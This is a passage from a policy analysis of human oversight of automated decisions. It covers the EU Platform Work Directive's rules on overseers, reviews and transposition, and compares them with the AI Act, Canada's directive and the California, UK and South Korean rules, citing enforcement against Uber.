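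This addresses the AI Act's main weakness on non-discrimination, the lack of a clear duty to compare results between groups. Suppose a platform suspends 300 of its 6,000 male couriers and 100 of its 1,000 female couriers in a year, or 5% of the men and 10% of the women. Each woman's file may list an ordinary reason, such as refusing too many late deliveries, but the platform could hardly claim to have evaluated equal treatment without comparing those two rates.

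Representatives can often explain patterns in a platform's data. In 2020, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders by cutting their access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. An attendance log shows a missed shift in both cases, but a union knows when there was a strike. Representatives may also call in an expert when a platform plans to introduce or substantially change a system. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate.

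The platform still runs the evaluation, and the representatives have no veto. The two-year interval is long for a courier who loses her income in the first month. Under the directive, representatives of self-employed couriers receive the results of the evaluation but have no right to take part in it. Platforms usually treat couriers as self-employed, so their representatives' right to take part often depends on another part of the directive, which presumes that a courier is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. The platform can then try to prove otherwise.

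Ethnic discrimination will be harder to find than sex discrimination. Article 7 forbids platforms from using their automated monitoring or decision-making systems to infer a worker's ethnic origin, religion or disability from personal data. This protects couriers from profiling but makes it harder for the platform to compare suspension rates between ethnic groups. The platform might run a voluntary survey separately from those systems, under the GDPR's strict conditions for sensitive data, or the representatives could collect reports from their members.

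### Protection for people who override

Article 10(2) of the directive requires the people who oversee and evaluate the system to have the necessary competence, training and authority, the same three things the AI Act requires. The directive adds that this authority must include overriding automated decisions. It also protects these people from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for doing their job. For example, if a reviewer reinstates 40 of 100 suspended couriers, the platform may not cut the reviewer's bonus for being too lenient.

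Overseers may find this protection hard to use. A courier who claims that a platform dismissed her for exercising her rights under the directive need only establish facts that suggest this was the reason, and the platform must then prove that it had another one. That rule, in Article 23, covers people who perform platform work and does not mention overseers. A reviewer dismissed for "poor performance" would have to rely on her country's ordinary rules of proof, unless its legislation goes further than the directive.

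A platform could also discourage overrides without punishing any, for example by setting a target of 30 cases an hour, because agreeing with the system is faster. The directive requires platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight. If a platform's system proposes 400 suspensions a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, the reviews take about 67 hours, or nine people working seven-and-a-half-hour shifts. The directive sets no staffing level, but that platform would struggle to justify having only one reviewer. The nearest equivalent in the AI Act is the "necessary support" in Article 26(2), which an employer could more easily interpret as a training course rather than more staff.

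### The courier's right to a human decision and a review

Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that causes them equivalent harm. This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which has an exception for consent. But the directive does not require whoever decides on a suspension to be one of the overseers whom Article 10(2) protects. A platform might have a small, protected team for evaluations and a much larger, unprotected one for suspensions. National laws should extend the protection to the people who decide on suspensions, because they are the ones under pressure to agree with the system.

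The rule also means that if a customer reports an assault at three in the morning, the platform needs someone awake to suspend the driver. A large company can afford a night shift, but this may be a serious expense for a small one.

Article 11 sets out what the courier can demand afterwards:

- an explanation, spoken or written, of any decision that an automated system took or supported;
- a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons;
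- written reasons for a suspension or similar decision, no later than the day it takes effect;
- a review on request, with a substantiated written reply within two weeks;
- a correction if the decision infringed her rights, or compensation if the platform can't correct it.

Under the AI Act, an applicant can obtain an explanation but not a new decision. The directive links the explanation to a new decision, providing the redress that the accountability ground requires. Courts can order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information, and data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit, which is the greater of €20 million and 4% of worldwide turnover.

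The platform may have to correct a decision before its reply to a request for review is due. It must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of adopting it, but it has two weeks from the courier's request for review to reply. If it suspends her on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, any correction is due by 15 March, but the reply is not due until 24 March. National legislators could avoid the problem by setting a separate deadline for corrections that follow a review.

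Article 11 also excludes "business users" (broadly, traders who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary). Some genuinely self-employed drivers may therefore have no right to a review under the directive, although a human would still have to decide whether to suspend them.

### Four countries met the deadline

A directive binds governments, which must write it into national law. Until they do, a courier cannot normally enforce it against a private company. The deadline for the Platform Work Directive was 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by the news site EUobserver. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic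 had met parts of the directive.

The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft law. Most of the Czech draft should take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Unions warn that some countries plan to use the implementation to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026).

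Countries that miss the deadline for transposing a directive risk fines. In 2025, the Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for transposing the whistleblower directive late. Meanwhile, the debate over national laws may neglect oversight. *A window of opportunity at risk*, a commentary on Germany's plans, argues that the discussion has increasingly narrowed to legal classification. Employment status matters a great deal to couriers, but a law could settle it and still copy Article 10 without clarifying who counts as a protected overseer.

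### Canada: a responsible official and four impact levels

Canada's federal government makes a senior official answerable. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives responsibility to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system, or to another person named by the head of the department. The directive binds federal departments but not private employers. It applies even if an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

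Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places the system on one of four levels, and the level determines how much human involvement the system needs. The table follows the directive's 2023 version.

| Level | Likely impact on people | Human role in the decision | Staff training | Approval before use |
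| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None required | None | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | None required | Documentation on the system | None |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | Set points for human intervention; a human makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | The same as level III | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

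Canada's government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to make senior officials more accountable and to strengthen the testing and monitoring of systems, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

Making a senior official responsible addresses a weakness in the AI Act, which places duties on the deploying organisation and requires it to appoint an overseer, who may be quite junior. An assistant deputy minister can hire more reviewers, change their targets or stop using the system, so the person who answers for the programme also controls it. However, the official will not know why an officer refused a particular claim, and the 2023 text does not protect an officer who departs from the system's recommendation.

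The impact levels reserve human review for the most serious decisions. But they depend on the department's answers about its own system, and they capture the effect on one person more easily than the total effect. A level II system could wrongly refuse a small grant to 4,000 people, most of them from one minority, without anyone having to review the refusals. Reviewers reading one file at a time would probably miss the pattern anyway. The directive's better safeguard is that departments must test the data and model for unintended bias before launch, and then monitor outcomes on a schedule, for systems at every level.

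The directive also deals with suppliers that withhold information. If a department buys proprietary software, the government must keep the right to examine and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to authorise outsiders to do so. Large public buyers can insist on this right, and smaller customers might benefit if suppliers then design their products to allow testing.

Affected people receive an explanation and, except at the lowest level, notice that the system is in use. The department must tell them about any existing way to challenge the decision, but the directive does not create a new one.

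### California, the UK and South Korea

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology. Businesses already using it for important decisions, including hiring, must comply by 1 January 2027. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22 of the GDPR. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan decisions.

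| Law | Who is responsible | What the overseer must be able to do | Specific protection for the overseer | What the affected person can demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's rules | The business, which can stay outside the rules by using a qualified human reviewer | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and change the decision | None | Notice, information about how the technology works, and an opt-out with exceptions |
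| UK Act | The organisation that makes the decision | Have "meaningful" involvement in it | None | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| South Korea's Act | The business operator that develops or offers the AI | Manage and supervise the system | None | An explanation of the main criteria, where technically and reasonably possible |

California's definition of human involvement is more precise than the AI Act's requirements for overseers in one respect. It requires the reviewer to analyse other relevant information as well as the output, so a recruiter who looks only at the score doesn't qualify. But the definition also determines whether the rules apply. If an employer has a reviewer who meets the three conditions, its ranking tool doesn't count as automated decision-making technology, and applicants don't get the notice, information and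 opt-out that the rules would otherwise require.

The EU avoided this result by classifying systems as high-risk whether or not a human is involved. The experiments on biased advice support this choice. The Americans who copied a biased AI could interpret its recommendations, had the candidates' CVs and were free to choose anyone. A reviewer in that position at a Californian employer might well meet the definition of human involvement while reproducing the tool's bias, which would leave applicants with fewer rights. California's approach gives the reviewer the duty of protecting applicants but doesn't protect the reviewer.

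The UK Act treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, organisations must consider how far the decision was based on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, and the ICO's draft criteria for employers are already fairly demanding. But the Act also permits most solely automated decisions if the organisation offers the safeguards in the table, with stricter limits for sensitive data. It therefore moves much of the human role from before the decision to after it, when applicants have to know enough to object.

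South Korea's duty of human supervision is the most general of the three. It does not specify the time or authority that supervisors need, so it leaves open the same questions as the AI Act. The government has announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

Colorado's new law divides liability for discrimination among companies according to their relative fault. This may encourage them to prevent discrimination, but does not by itself give a reviewer more time or authority.

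### Evidence from practice

The Platform Work Directive is too new for anyone to have measured its effects, and the European Commission has until 2 December 2029 to review how it is working. The nearest evidence comes from Uber, which the Dutch data protection authority fined under the GDPR. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

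The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A legal requirement for human decisions can therefore change what a large company does, although the fine came about four years after the period the authority examined. It is unclear from the outcome whether the people who now decide treat drivers more fairly than the software did.

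Some evidence suggests that automated suspensions are often wrong. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly 15 in every 100 workers surveyed, were later cleared. If the workers' accounts are accurate, a competent reviewer could have prevented many of these suspensions before anyone lost income. The figures do not show whether some groups suffered more than others, so they support a right to review more than the non-discrimination ground.

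Canada's directive has applied to new systems since April 2020, long enough for researchers to study it. Its published impact assessments and peer reviews can show that a department followed the procedure. To find out whether the human role at levels III and IV makes decisions fairer, researchers would need to know how often officers departed from the system's recommendation, for which groups, and how many of those decisions were upheld when challenged.

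Researchers could also make use of the slow transposition of the Platform Work Directive. Estonia met the deadline but Latvia did not, so a platform that operates in both may have to treat its drivers differently in each for a time. Researchers could compare how many drivers it suspends in each country, how many it reinstates after a review, and whether the rates differ between women and men. They would also need figures from before December 2026, since the two countries may have differed already.
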